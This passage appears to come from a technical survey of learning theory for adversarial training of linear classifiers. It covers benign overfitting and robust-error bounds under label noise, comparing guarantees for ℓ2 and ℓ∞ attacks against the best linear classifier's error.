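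Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, prove benign overfitting of the ordinary max-margin classifier under much weaker assumptions on the inputs than earlier work, and find a phase transition in the error bounds when labels are noisy. They study clean data, but their bounds on clean test error also apply to ℓ2 adversarial training because it converges to the same classifier. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a non-linear model and finds that the robust error exceeds the clean error by a term that grows with the perturbation radius and the model's complexity.

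### Data that no linear classifier separates

When there are more examples than features, wrong labels usually make the training data linearly inseparable, and adversarial training then has no limiting direction. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) still bounds the trained classifier's robust error. The bound allows any relation between inputs and labels, and compares this error with OPT, the lowest robust error that any linear classifier achieves.

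The first result covers attack norms from ℓ2 to ℓ∞. It assumes that every input, including those the best classifier gets wrong, lies at least γ_0 from that classifier's boundary. If the attack radius is (1 − ν)γ_0, adversarial training reaches a robust error of order OPT/(νγ_0), up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee requires a number of examples at least of order 1/(γ_0⁴ν²OPT²).

The second result replaces the gap around the boundary with a condition on the density of the inputs. In every two-dimensional projection, the density must be bounded above, and also bounded away from zero near the origin. The robust error is then of order √OPT for ℓ2 attacks, and d^(1/4)√OPT + √d·OPT for ℓ∞ attacks, again up to logarithms. If OPT is 1%, the ℓ2 bound is therefore of order 10%. (For ℓ2 attacks they also assume that inputs have length at most 1. In d dimensions this forces the upper bound on the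 density to grow at least in proportion to d, so the constants can't be independent of dimension as stated.)

A different loss gives better guarantees. The logistic loss keeps growing as an example's score becomes more negative, so a few badly misclassified examples can strongly influence training. Zou and colleagues replace it with a bounded, non-convex loss and rescale the weights to unit dual norm after every step. The robust error is then of order OPT for ℓ2 attacks and at most of order d^(1/4)·OPT for ℓ∞ attacks. These bounds require the attack radius to be small and the best classifier's clean error to be small relative to that radius.

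All these guarantees hold for some step within a stated number of steps, not necessarily the last. One can choose the step by measuring robust error on held-out data, which takes little compute for a linear classifier.
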